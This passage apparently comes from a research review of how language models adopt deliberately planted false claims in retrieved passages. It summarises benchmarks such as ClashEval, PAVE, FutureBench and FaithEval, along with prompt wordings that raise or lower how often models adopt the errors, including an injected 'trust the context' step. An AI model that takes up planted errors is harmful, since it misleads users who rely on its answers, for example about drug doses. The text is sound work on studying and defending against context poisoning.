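In the ClashEval examples, GPT-4 rejected comical names and tenfold doses, but other models answered questions about clinical trials in nearly the same way even when the evidence made far stranger claims. The questions probably explain much of this difference. When ClashEval asks for a maximum dose, a model that rejects the dose in the evidence can give another one. A model has no ready answer to whether a toaster reduces deaths more than a placebo, so it can reject the evidence only by rejecting the question.

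The clinical questions also begin with phrases like "Given these studies". If the trial reports describe better results with a toaster, "higher" is an accurate summary of them, even though it is bad medical advice. Mo and colleagues criticize the models for giving such confident summaries with so few warnings, which would matter a good deal if a patient were reading. They don't argue that models should always override the evidence they are given.

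No one has tested either explanation directly. A test could keep the real treatment in the question and mention mustard gas only in the trial reports, or it could ask an open question, such as which treatment lowers blood pressure. A model that followed the reports would then have replaced something it knew with something absurd, which is much closer to adopting a planted error.

Other results suggest that the task matters at least as much as how absurd the error is. Models asked to restate a source mostly do so, whether or not the source is believable. When Kochelka and colleagues had models put false records into sentences, faithfulness fell only slightly, and the copying task in *Task Matters* gave a similar result.

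The size of an error therefore predicts average adoption fairly well when a question asks for a fact and the model has a competing answer. For a single passage, it predicts adoption much less reliably than which values the model would treat as believable, as the two record times with tenfold errors show. When a model has little firm knowledge of a subject, it may treat almost any claim as believable, which could be why the models Luo and colleagues tested adopted the plausible psychology documents most often. When a user asks for a summary of the evidence, the model may not point out even an enormous error.

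## How confidence in the prior answer affects adoption

A model's confidence in its own answer should also affect whether it adopts a planted error. A model that is nearly certain of an Olympic record has better grounds for rejecting a false one than a model that is guessing. ClashEval found that models adopted errors less often when they were more confident in their own answers, though the pattern was fairly weak. Other experiments have found large effects in some setups and almost none in others, partly because researchers measure confidence in different ways.

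### Turning token probabilities into a confidence score

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and the token probability is the probability it gave to the token it wrote. If a model writes "49.45" as three tokens, "49", "." and "45", with probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.216.

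That product shrinks as an answer gets longer, even if the model is equally sure of every token. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms of the probabilities and convert the result back:

(ln 0.8 + ln 0.9 + ln 0.3) / 3 = (−0.223 − 0.105 − 1.204) / 3 ≈ −0.511

e^(−0.511) ≈ 0.60

For an answer of n tokens, the general formula, as given in *LUMOS* (2026), is

confidence = exp[(1/n) · Σ ln p(token | question, earlier tokens)].

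The score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here the cube root of 0.216, or 0.60. It measures how readily the model produced this wording, so a score of 0.60 doesn't mean the answer has a 60% chance of being right.

### ClashEval's ten bins

Wu and colleagues calculated confidence from the average log probability of the tokens in each prior answer. They could do this only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, which provide token probabilities. They sorted the prior answers by confidence into ten equally wide bins between 0 and 1. They then plotted how often the model's answer agreed with the passage it was given, and fitted a straight line for each domain.

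Every line relating adoption to confidence sloped downward, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. A slope of −0.45 means that the model follows the passage 4.5 percentage points less often for each 0.1 increase in confidence. If a model follows 80% of passages at a confidence of 0.2, a slope of −0.45 implies that it would follow 53%, still more than half, at a confidence of 0.8. A slope of −0.1 implies that it would follow 74%.

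Confidence affected adoption more for questions about years than for news questions. That makes sense, because the models could answer few of the news questions unaided, and any confident answers to the rest were wrong. The plotted share counts all agreement with the passage, whether the prior answer was right or wrong, so the slopes don't show how much confidence keeps models from abandoning right answers. Wu and colleagues still found the pattern useful enough to build a correction method on it.

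### Why a high score isn't the same as knowledge

A low confidence score can reflect doubt about the wording instead of the fact. A model may be sure that a dose is 30 mg but equally likely to write "mg" or "milligrams", which would give each form a probability of only 0.5. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) warns that one unusual word can lower the score of an answer whose other tokens are all likely.

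Extra words can also inflate the confidence score. Suppose the model puts "49.45" in a ten-token sentence and gives the other seven tokens a probability of 1. Its score rises from 0.60 to 0.86, the tenth root of 0.216, although the probability it gives the time is unchanged. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025), which examines how length affects such scores, notes that averaging reduces the bias but leaves the scores poorly calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, answers with a confidence of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

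ClashEval's own figures show how far the scores are from that:

| Domain | GPT-4o: right unaided | GPT-4o: mean confidence | Llama-3: right unaided | Llama-3: mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 57.8% | 81.8% | 31.7% | 79.3% |
| News | 8.8% | 46.9% | 7.1% | 60.8% |
| Years | 54.0% | 77.3% | 16.0% | 72.0% |
| Olympic records | 62.8% | 49.8% | 37.7% | 75.7% |
| Names | 44.5% | 84.7% | 16.5% | 77.0% |
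| Places | 57.5% | 87.7% | 29.0% | 85.3% |

Llama-3 was overconfident in every domain, and GPT-4o in every domain except Olympic records. GPT-4o answered correctly more often on records than on names, yet its average confidence was 35 points lower on records. A confidence score of 0.7 would therefore be high for a record and low for a name, and comparing scores directly across the two domains would wrongly rank its accuracy on names above its accuracy on records.

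### Familiar names

Researchers can also estimate how often a model came across the subject in training. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, expected models to rely more on their own knowledge of familiar entities, such as well-known people and places. They first defined the persuasion score of a context c for a question q:

ψ(c, q) = Σ p(a | c, q) · ln [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)],

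where the sum runs over the possible answers a. The first probability applies with that context in the prompt, and p(a | q) is the average over all contexts. The susceptibility score of the question is the average persuasion score:

χ(q) = Σ p(c) · ψ(c, q),

where the sum runs over the contexts.

Suppose there are two equally likely contexts, each giving a different false capital for the same country. A model that always copies the context has a susceptibility score of ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that always gives the true capital scores 0, and one that gives the true capital 80% of the time and otherwise copies the context scores about 0.14. The score measures how much the answers change with the context, regardless of whether they are right, so a model that guesses the same way whatever it reads would also score 0.

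Du and colleagues tested 122 kinds of fact, each with 50 real entities and 50 invented ones, on Pythia, a family of open models whose training text is public. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The researchers also counted how often an entity and its answer occurred within 50 words of each other in the training text. This count correlated weakly with susceptibility (−0.23). Frequent pairs rarely had very high susceptibility scores, while rare pairs had both high and low ones.

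These scores are very different from adoption rates. For each kind of fact, only six of the 600 contexts mention a given entity, so 99% of the contexts in the average are about something else. Du and colleagues also looked only at the first token of the answer to save computation, which can't distinguish answers that start with the same token.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated a 2023 experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick on 31 open models. A typical prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. Of the 31 models, 17 gave the real capital clearly more often when the country's name was common in ordinary text. Pythia-12B gave the real capital in 10.9% of prompts about the tenth of countries with the least common names, and in 74.5% of prompts about the tenth with the most common names.

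Qwen3-14B showed no such effect, with rates of 2.4% and 0.3%. It gave the real capital so rarely that familiarity could hardly affect the rate. The model could still recall the capitals, and phrasing had a larger effect than any difference in familiarity. When the researchers replaced the question with the opening words "Of course, the capital of Poland is", using the same form for other countries, the model preferred the real capital in 95.0% of prompts, compared with 0.0% for the standard question.

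*LMEnt* (2025) followed a model with about a billion parameters through its training and tested whether it would accept false statements, such as the claim that Rome is the capital of France. The model accepted a false answer more readily if that answer had rarely appeared alongside the subject in training.

### Confidence in right and wrong verdicts

Unlike these measures, the PAVE benchmark separates confident knowledge from confident error. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. A model first judges whether a claim is true or false several times without evidence (ten times in the main results). If all the verdicts agree, PAVE classes the model as confident about that claim. It then sorts the claims into four groups by whether the model was confident and whether its prior verdict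 was right.

The model then judges the claim again with evidence. If its prior was right, it gets misleading evidence, and if its prior was wrong, it gets accurate evidence. The main measures are

persistence = share of right priors that stay right with misleading evidence,

correction = share of wrong priors that become right with accurate evidence,

margin = correction + persistence − 1.

The margin is positive if accurate evidence corrects the model more often than misleading evidence misleads it. Because there are only two verdicts, one minus persistence is effectively the rate at which the model adopts misleading evidence when its prior answer was right. The "misled" columns below use this conversion.

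| Model | Misled, confident | Misled, uncertain | Corrected, confident | Corrected, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 56.0% | 40.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.7% | 51.5% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 50.6% | 51.2% | 42.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.4% | 39.2% | 29.8% | 47.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.4% | 44.2% | 26.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.8% | 74.7% | 24.7% | 57.6% |
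| Llama-3 8B | 70.1% | 67.0% | 30.8% | 40.2% |

Four models were clearly more likely to keep a right verdict when they were confident in it, while confidence made almost no difference in Phi-4. Llama-3 8B and Qwen3-32B were less likely to keep right verdicts when confident. I would give the Qwen result little weight, because only 3.2% of the claims were in its uncertain-but-right group, and its persistence on confident claims had a standard deviation of about 23 points.

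Confidence had a more consistent effect on wrong verdicts. All seven models were harder to correct when they were confident, although the difference for Mistral-7B was under one point. The same cause seems to make models keep both right and wrong answers.

Sun and colleagues also report the odds of influence, which are the share of verdicts that changed divided by the share that didn't. For DeepSeek-V3's confident right verdicts, the odds are 28.3 / 71.7, or 0.395. Some of the printed odds don't match the printed rates. GPT-4o mini corrected 57.59% of its uncertain wrong verdicts, which gives odds of about 1.36, but the listed value is 0.345. The rates are probably safer to use.

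The published margins are also easy to misread because each is the sum of a model's margins on confident and uncertain claims. DeepSeek-V3's +0.235, the best of the seven, is the sum of about 0.125 and 0.110. It is the only model with a positive margin on confident claims alone.

Agreement across ten runs is also only a rough sign of knowledge when there are two possible verdicts. A model biased toward rejecting claims would give the same verdict ten times even with no information about the subject. This may have happened with Mistral-7B, since 86% of its confident correct verdicts were rejections.

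### Famous and obscure facts in newer models

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used the popularity of a question's subject to measure the strength of the model's prior answer. The 450 questions come from PopQA and are split into three groups of 150 by their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. Subjects in the obscure group have 27 to 373 views, and those in the famous group have 2,893 to 492,490. For each question, a program picked a false answer of the same type as the correct one and put it in a short, assertive sentence. One sentence names David Nutter as the director of a film that Gus Trikonis directed.

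Five models answered each question without any document, then under three other conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the false sentence and the question. The second added "You said", followed by the model's closed-book answer. The third was a two-turn conversation in which that answer appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees."

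The table gives the share of responses that followed the false sentence, for obscure facts and then for famous ones.

| Model | Right unaided, all facts | Sentence alone | After "You said" | After its own reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 100% / 98.7% | 98.0% / 91.3% | 95.3% / 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 99.3% / 98.7% | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.7% / 98.0% | 96.0% / 94.5% |
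| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 97.3% / 94.0% | 83.3% / 78.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 94.7% / 72.0% | 82.0% / 52.7% | 84.6% / 53.8% |

With the sentence alone, four models followed it almost every time, however famous the subject was. Once the model had given its own answer in the conversation, popularity made a difference of more than 20 points in every model except Gemini. (The paper's discussion says that GPT-5.5 followed 94.6% of the false sentences about famous facts, but that is the figure for obscure ones.)

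A regression gave a similar result. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of page views (roughly a 2.7-fold increase if the logarithm is natural) reduced the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%. The effect was least certain for Gemini, and it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated answers matching neither source as a separate outcome.

Jeripity Venkata also tested whether the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry predicted resistance, as a sign of how consistently the training text states the fact. The edit count did not predict resistance and had almost no correlation with popularity. However, it includes edits to everything in the subject's entry, so it is a weak measure of how stable any one fact is.

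### Did the models know these facts?

Without a document, the models got between 38% and 60% of the facts wrong, and the follow rates include those facts. The rates therefore don't measure how often models adopt misleading evidence about facts they know, so they aren't directly comparable with ClashEval's rates.

The published counts for the sentence-alone test give a minimum adoption rate for facts each model already knew. Claude had 234 correct prior answers and followed all but four of the 450 false sentences. Even if all four were about facts it knew, it adopted the error on 230 of the 234, or 98%. The same calculation gives minimums of 97% for GPT-5.5, 95% for Gemini, 90% for DeepSeek and 69% for Llama. Ignorance therefore doesn't explain the near-total adoption in the first four models.

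The popularity effect in the two-turn test is harder to interpret. Suppose a model follows 95% of false sentences when its prior answer was wrong and 70% when it was right. If it knows 20% of the obscure facts and 90% of the famous ones, it will follow 90% of false sentences about obscure facts and 72.5% of those about famous ones, even though popularity has no further effect on the facts it knows. The regression used popularity as its only predictor, and Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that it didn't control for whether the prior answer was right.

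In the "You said" test, Llama followed 83.0% of false sentences when its prior answer had been wrong and 56.6% when it had been right. In the other four models, the gap was under five points and not statistically significant. The paper doesn't give this breakdown for the two-turn test, where it would matter most.

### Why the model's own reply might matter

The two-turn prompt differs from the others in its conversation format, and it also includes a warning that the new source disagrees. The warning alone might make a model resist more.

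In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model changes its answer less often when it can see that answer. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then received advice supposedly from another language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers either left the first answer visible or replaced it with "xx". When the advice contradicted its first choice, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time if it could see the choice and 85.0% if it couldn't.

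Copying the visible answer doesn't seem to explain all of this. In a separate test about which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes showed the model a wrong answer and presented it as the model's own. The model changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the answer shown was really its own.

Pham and Tran found a similar benefit from having a model write down what it knows before answering. On questions their Qwen model could answer unaided, it gave the right answer in only 8.2% of trials with a wrong context, even though the prompt allowed it to use its own knowledge. Adding its written notes to the prompt raised this to 67.0%. The increase was smaller for their Llama model, from 12.0% to 32.2%.

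### Telling the model which source to use

Jeripity Venkata also tested the five models on 100 of the facts under two instructions. The first was to answer only from the document. The second was to use their own knowledge, with a warning that the document might contain errors. The false sentence for each fact was the same under both instructions.

When told to use only the document, all five models followed it in essentially every response that matched either the document or their own knowledge. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 still followed the document in 6.1% of such responses, Claude in 7.6%, Gemini in 11.8%, Llama in 50.6% and DeepSeek in 70.8%. These percentages appear to exclude answers that matched neither source, because the separate figures for obscure, middling and famous facts imply lower rates over all 100 facts: 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude, 6% for Gemini, 41% for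 Llama and 63% for DeepSeek.

The same arithmetic implies that about a third of Claude's responses and half of Gemini's matched neither the false sentence nor the prior answer. The instruction stopped those models from copying the error, but it often didn't restore their prior answer. The scoring program may have missed some matches, since it ignored words shorter than six characters and could miss short surnames.

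Popularity still had an effect under the own-knowledge instruction. Llama followed 55.9% of the false sentences about obscure facts and 27.3% of those about famous ones. Claude followed 11.8% and 0%.

### Absurd replacements

Llama was the only model to show a large popularity effect when given the sentence alone. Jeripity Venkata read the 60 cases in which Llama kept its prior answer and found that this answer was correct in most of them. But some of the false answers in the sentences were absurd. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of US senator Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, a film-maker who died in the 1960s, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008.

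Popularity is an imperfect measure of prior strength because a model knows more about famous subjects, which gives it more ways to notice that a randomly chosen answer is impossible. For example, it could reject an Assyrian king as Rand Paul's father without knowing who his father is.

After Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions, Llama's popularity effect in the two-turn test was weaker but still statistically significant. Cramér's V, a measure of association between 0 and 1, fell from 0.34 to 0.16. This is a harsh test because it removes cases of real resistance along with the absurd items. A better test would use equally plausible false answers for famous and obscure subjects.

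### Reconciling the results with ClashEval

ClashEval found that confidence affected adoption when the model saw a single passage and the conversation contained no earlier reply. In the most similar test, Jeripity Venkata found that popularity had almost no effect. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that follows 99% of false sentences resists too rarely for any measure of confidence to predict much.

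In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, when Gemma couldn't see its first answer and the contrary advice had a stated accuracy of 50%, it usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77 and usually kept its answer if its confidence was higher. At a stated accuracy of 70%, the threshold rose to 0.96. At higher stated accuracies, Gemma switched nearly every time, so the effect of confidence could no longer be measured. A bare, assertive sentence may affect the newer models in the same way as advice with a very high stated accuracy.

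ClashEval's passages were easier to reject because some contained tenfold doses or comical names. Zhou and colleagues' results on ClashEval's questions fit this explanation, since the models' agreement with the passage fell quickly as the error grew, but only on facts they knew well. The measures also differ, because token probability describes one model's answer to one question, while page views describe the subject and are the same for every model. For example, a film's page can have many views even though a model is unsure who directed it.

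These findings still partly conflict. Jeripity Venkata argues that the strength of a prior matters mainly once the model has explicitly stated its own answer, but Fouilhé and colleagues found a familiarity effect in 17 models that saw only a contradicting sentence. Llama 4 also showed a familiarity effect, and confidence protected several of the models in PAVE even though their prompts contained no earlier reply. Stating an answer first may strengthen the effect, but it can't be necessary.

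The adoption rates are also hard to reconcile. GPT-4o adopted 60.8% of ClashEval's wrong passages on questions it could answer, when instructed to use them. GPT-5.5 adopted at least 97% of the false sentences about facts it knew, without any instruction. ClashEval's extreme errors and the leftover clues in its web pages might explain the gap, or newer models may be more likely to accept what a user tells them. Finding out would require testing old and new models on the same questions, with the same errors in both formats.

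## How instructions change adoption, and when following a wrong passage is correct

The ClashEval rates in earlier sections come from a single instruction to use the retrieved context to answer the question. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with a stricter and a looser prompt. In the strict prompt, they told the model to "absolutely strictly adhere" to the context and not rely on its previous knowledge. In the loose one, they told it to consider the context but use "reasonable judgment based on what you know" about the subject.

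GPT-4 followed the passage less often with the loose prompt than with the strict one. That rate also fell more steeply as the model's confidence in its prior answer rose, so the loose wording made the most difference when GPT-4 was fairly sure of its answer. Wu and colleagues published these results only as curves for one model. The curves include questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, so they don't show how many right answers the loose prompt preserved or how many corrections it prevented. Newer models also respond strongly to such wording, as GPT-5.5 did in Jeripity Venkata's test.

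### A check that raised adoption

Lai and Huang used FutureBench to test an obvious safeguard, having the model check the passage before answering, and found that it can backfire. The benchmark has 3,629 English questions from TiEBe, a collection of dated questions about notable events. Of these, 1,827 concern events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the reported knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which training text ends) of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 concern events between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models in the study. The sixth model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered only the newer questions because it was unavailable when the researchers ran the older ones.

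Each question comes with three passages of similar length in the same news style. One supports the true answer, one supports a planted false answer, and one contains no answer. Every prompt uses the same passages, so a change in adoption should come from the prompt. (The researchers ran some prompts later than others, and a provider could have changed its model in between.)

The Baseline prompt includes a warning that the passage may be incorrect. If it contradicts what the model knows, the model should give the answer it believes. Under the Verify prompt, the model must first check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, then answer from it or abstain. Both prompts forbid any explanation. The results for events before the cutoff were:

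| Model | Adoption, Baseline | Adoption, Verify | Right with true passage, Baseline | Right with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 77.4% | 55.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 82.9% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 84.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |

Verify made all five models worse on both measures. The change was largest for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, which began adopting the planted answer on 976 questions and stopped on only six. For example, one question asked whom Joe Biden had picked in December 2020 to lead the US health department. o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra both without a passage and under Baseline with a passage that named Julian Castro, but it answered Castro under Verify.

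These rates cover all the older questions, including those the models couldn't answer unaided. On the questions each model could answer unaided, the adoption rate rose from 21.9% to about 82% for o4-mini and from 33.1% to about 70% for GPT-5.1. Of GPT-5.1's 599 new adoptions, 552 replaced an answer that had been right under Baseline.

### What the model was checking

Verify adds a check to Baseline and changes which source takes precedence when the passage contradicts the model's own belief. Baseline favors the model's belief, while Verify makes the passage the "primary basis" for the decision and lets the model use its own knowledge only to detect obvious contradictions or unsupported claims.

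The check is also weak, because the model only has to decide whether the passage contains enough evidence, is relevant and agrees with itself. It doesn't have to recall who got the job, so a fluent news story that consistently names Castro passes, and the model is then instructed to answer from it.

With true passages, most of the lost accuracy came from abstention. GPT-5.1 lost 550 correct answers when the prompt changed from Baseline to Verify, and 536 of those became abstentions. Under Verify, models sometimes abstained when given the true passage but accepted the wrong answer when given the false passage for the same question. For example, o4-mini was asked which caucus Marjorie Taylor Greene and Paul Gosar had tried to form in April 2021. Under Baseline, it answered correctly with both passages. Under Verify, it abstained when the passage correctly named the America First Caucus, but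 accepted "Freedom First Caucus" from the false passage. This happened on 195 of the 877 questions that o4-mini had answered correctly with both passages under Baseline, and on 186 of 958 for GPT-5.1.

Oddly, the check rejected true passages more readily than false ones. This may be partly because the true passages state their answers less plainly. Even under Baseline, four of the six models adopted false answers more often than they gave true ones from true passages on the newer events, which the models could rarely answer unaided. A difference in plainness wouldn't affect comparisons between prompts, but it would make a model's adoption rate hard to compare directly with its accuracy on true passages.

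### Events the models hadn't learned about

On events after the cutoff, the models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of questions correctly without a passage, so Verify could displace few correct answers. Adoption of errors was already high under Baseline, from 71.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 94.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. Under Verify, only o4-mini's rate clearly rose, from 80.5% to 94.2%. The rates for GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini hardly changed, while DeepSeek-V3's fell by 4.4 points, Claude's by 10.7 and Llama's by 12.0.

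Those falls came mostly from abstentions. Claude stopped adopting the planted answer on 247 questions, but it abstained on 243 of them and answered only four correctly. Abstaining is still better than repeating a falsehood, but Claude also withheld correct answers, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

To separate the check from the change in priority, Lai and Huang ran two more prompts on the 902 most recent questions. Under Passage-first, the model should prefer the passage to its own knowledge, without checking it. Under Soft, it weighs the two and prefers its own knowledge if the passage seems wrong. The adoption rates were:

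| Prompt | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95.1% | 90.7% | 95.1% | 93.6% | 82.3% |
| Passage-first | 97.0% | 96.7% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Verify | 92.2% | 79.2% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Soft | 94.6% | 92.0% | 94.5% | 92.7% | 69.0% |

All five models adopted more errors when instructed to give the passage priority (Passage-first), and all adopted fewer under Verify than under Passage-first. In o4-mini, adoption rose 15.1 points under Passage-first and was only 1.8 points lower under Verify, a net increase of 13.3. Llama's adoption rose 6.0 points and then fell 17.5, a net decrease of 11.5.

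So the priority rule probably caused the model to adopt errors on older events too, though Lai and Huang didn't run Passage-first on those questions. Checking can't be credited with the whole drop in adoption from Passage-first to Verify, because Verify also tells the model to abstain if the passage is unreliable. Passage-first doesn't offer that option, and most of the responses that stopped adopting errors were abstentions.

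### Recovering the displaced answers

A prompt called Adversarial-Aware restored most of the lost answers. It includes a warning that the passage may be "deliberately misleading" and instructs the model to favor its own knowledge, assuming that the passage is probably wrong if the two disagree.

On older events, GPT-5.1 recovered 546 of the 552 right answers that Verify had displaced, and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. The other three models recovered between 82.5% and 94.7% of theirs. Accuracy with true passages stayed within one percentage point of Baseline in every model. On the 902 newest questions, which Lai and Huang ran only on o4-mini, adoption was 75.2%, below both Baseline and Verify. Accuracy with true passages on these questions was 2.5 points lower than under Baseline, the same drop as under Verify.

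The warning helped some models much more than others. With the warning, on older questions that they could answer unaided, GPT-5.1 still adopted 12.9% of planted errors and GPT-4.1 mini adopted 53.5%. The Knowledge-Anchor prompt, which asks the model to settle on its own answer before reading the passage, did not work as well. With this prompt, o4-mini's adoption rate on the newest questions was 84.1%, slightly higher than with the Baseline prompt. It could answer few of those questions unaided, so it usually had no correct answer of its own to keep.

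The small downside of Adversarial-Aware may also depend on the questions. When a fact can change, such as a drug's recommended dose or the holder of an office, a model that assumes a contradicting passage is wrong would reject a correct update to something it learned years ago. FutureBench contains few such cases because its questions mostly concern single dated events, and facts like who Biden nominated in December 2020 don't change.

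### Altered passages that raised accuracy

*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind RGB) also compared prompts on altered passages. Its benchmark, Epi-Scale, has 2,250 items drawn equally from Natural Questions, the fact-checking set FEVER, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each item has a clean passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also the main model tested, made the alterations by swapping a name, shifting a date, or adding a logical contradiction or distracting evidence.

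The standard prompt instructs the model to answer "based on the context". The conflict-aware prompt instructs it to use the passage if the passage fits well-established facts, and otherwise to prefer the more reliable information. The longest prompt breaks the task into five steps, a method called context-driven decomposition. The model writes down the answer implied by the passage, gives its own answer, compares the two, isolates the claim that causes any conflict and tests it against established facts, and then decides.

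| Gemini 2.5 Flash, share correct | Name swap | Contradiction | Date shift | Distractor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 43.7% | 40.7% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 44.7% |
| Standard prompt | 58.4% | 56.0% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 63.0% |
| Conflict-aware prompt | 79.3% | 75.4% | 70.0% | 69.2% | 73.5% |
| Decomposition | 88.0% | 83.2% | 71.3% | 69.9% | 78.1% |

A single instruction to watch for conflicts produced about two-thirds of the total improvement. Decomposition improved results further, but only when the alteration was one identifiable false claim. With shifted dates and distractors, the three prompts scored about the same.

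The first row makes the others hard to interpret. Gemini answered 44.7% of the questions correctly with no passage and 63.0% with an altered one, so the passages meant to mislead it raised its accuracy by 18 points. If an altered passage contained no evidence for the true answer, a model could do no better than rely on what it already knew.

Faulty items explain only a little of this. In a hand check of 200 altered passages, 92% contained a valid conflict. If Gemini had answered correctly on all of the other 8% and on 44.7% of the valid items, its accuracy would be about 49%, still far below 63.0%. Many of the altered passages must therefore have helped it. Some may have helped it recall the answer or supplied the exact wording that the scoring program expected. The researchers think that many alterations changed one claim and left other evidence for the answer in place.

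The scores show that some prompts led to more right answers than others on the same altered passages. But 63.0% isn't a rate of resistance to planted errors, and the other 37% isn't an adoption rate. Gemini couldn't answer more than half of the questions unaided, and the researchers didn't report results separately for those it could.

Even that comparison has a flaw. With decomposition, Gemini scored 78.1% on altered passages but only 67.2% on clean ones. Leftover evidence can't explain this, since a clean passage should contain at least as much of it. The researchers suggest that their string matching may have credited hedged answers, which would inflate the score for a prompt that has the model weigh two candidates. Gemini's score on clean passages was also much lower than the 84.9% it got with the standard prompt.

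The researchers tried a five-step prompt with empty steps, such as restating the question, to see whether longer output alone explained the gain. Accuracy fell to 40.1%. But the last empty step was to answer "based on the context", whereas the decomposition prompt calls for the most factually reliable answer. So the two prompts differ in which source they prioritize as well as in the content of their steps, and FutureBench suggests that source priority alone can matter a great deal.

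Three Claude models also scored 2.2 to 4.6 points higher with decomposition than with the standard prompt, but their written steps may not have caused the improvement. When the researchers inserted into the reasoning a statement that no conflict existed and that the model would trust the context, Gemini's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 28.0%, while the Claude models' accuracy hardly changed.

### A benchmark that marks the false answer correct

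Unlike the benchmarks described so far, *FaithEval* scored a model as correct when it repeated a planted error. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took about 1,000 school science questions, picked one wrong option for each at random, and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented evidence for it. The tested model had to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

One question asks why a tree branch floats on water. The passage describes wood as magnetic, citing sixteenth-century observations with natural magnets and Scandinavian shipbuilders who used magnetized timber. The same response gets opposite marks under the two standards:

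| Response | FaithEval | A planted-error benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| "Wood is magnetic." | Correct | Wrong: adopted the planted error |
| "Wood is buoyant." | Wrong | Correct |
| "The passage says wood is magnetic, but branches float because wood is buoyant." | Correct, because it mentions the expected answer | Correct, with a warning |

GPT-4o answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. With the false passages, it gave the planted answer 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues present this as a poor score for faithfulness, since people who read a sample of the passages chose the answer the passage supported 95% of the time. In a planted-error benchmark, the same 47.5% would be the adoption rate and would be considered too high.

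The rankings with and without passages differ just as sharply. Of 18 models, GPT-4o ranked first without passages and 17th with them, while Mistral 7B rose from last to third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked near the top both times, so a model can answer the science questions correctly on its own and still answer from the passage when instructed to. Luo and colleagues later reused FaithEval items but counted the planted answer as an error.

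Some of GPT-4o's "unfaithful" answers may be reasonable readings. The published passage ends with the claim that magnetism "adds an extra layer of intrigue" to why a branch may stay afloat, which is weaker than claiming that it keeps the branch up. Magnetism is still the only one of the four options with any support in the text.

### Answering a question and reporting a source

In the 2023 paper on RGB, Chen and colleagues conceded that retrieval-augmented generation isn't designed to correct errors in its documents, because it assumes that the model "lacks knowledge and relies on retrieved documents". They tested for correction anyway because the internet contains so much false information. Their prompt warned models about errors and asked for the right answer, so a model that repeated an error both got the fact wrong and failed to follow its instructions.

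The case for accuracy is strongest when someone asks a factual question. A nurse who asks for the maximum dose of olanzapine wants the correct dose and probably doesn't care which page the system fetched. A wrong answer of 45 mg is just as dangerous when it matches a bad source. The person asking may never see the passage, and so can't tell that the model had a better answer.

Following a retrieved passage can be reasonable even when the passage is wrong. Many systems retrieve private contracts, patient records or recent news, where a model's own beliefs are of little use. A model can't easily tell a planted error from a fact that has changed since its training. Ming and colleagues also argue that unsupported answers can erode users' trust, particularly in healthcare, finance and law.

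A model asked to summarise a document should clearly be faithful to it, even where the document is wrong. A fact-checker who asks for a summary of a misleading article needs to know what the article claims, so a summary that quietly removes the errors is useless for that purpose. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that extracts clinical notes, which should record the symptoms a patient reports even if they conflict with medical knowledge.

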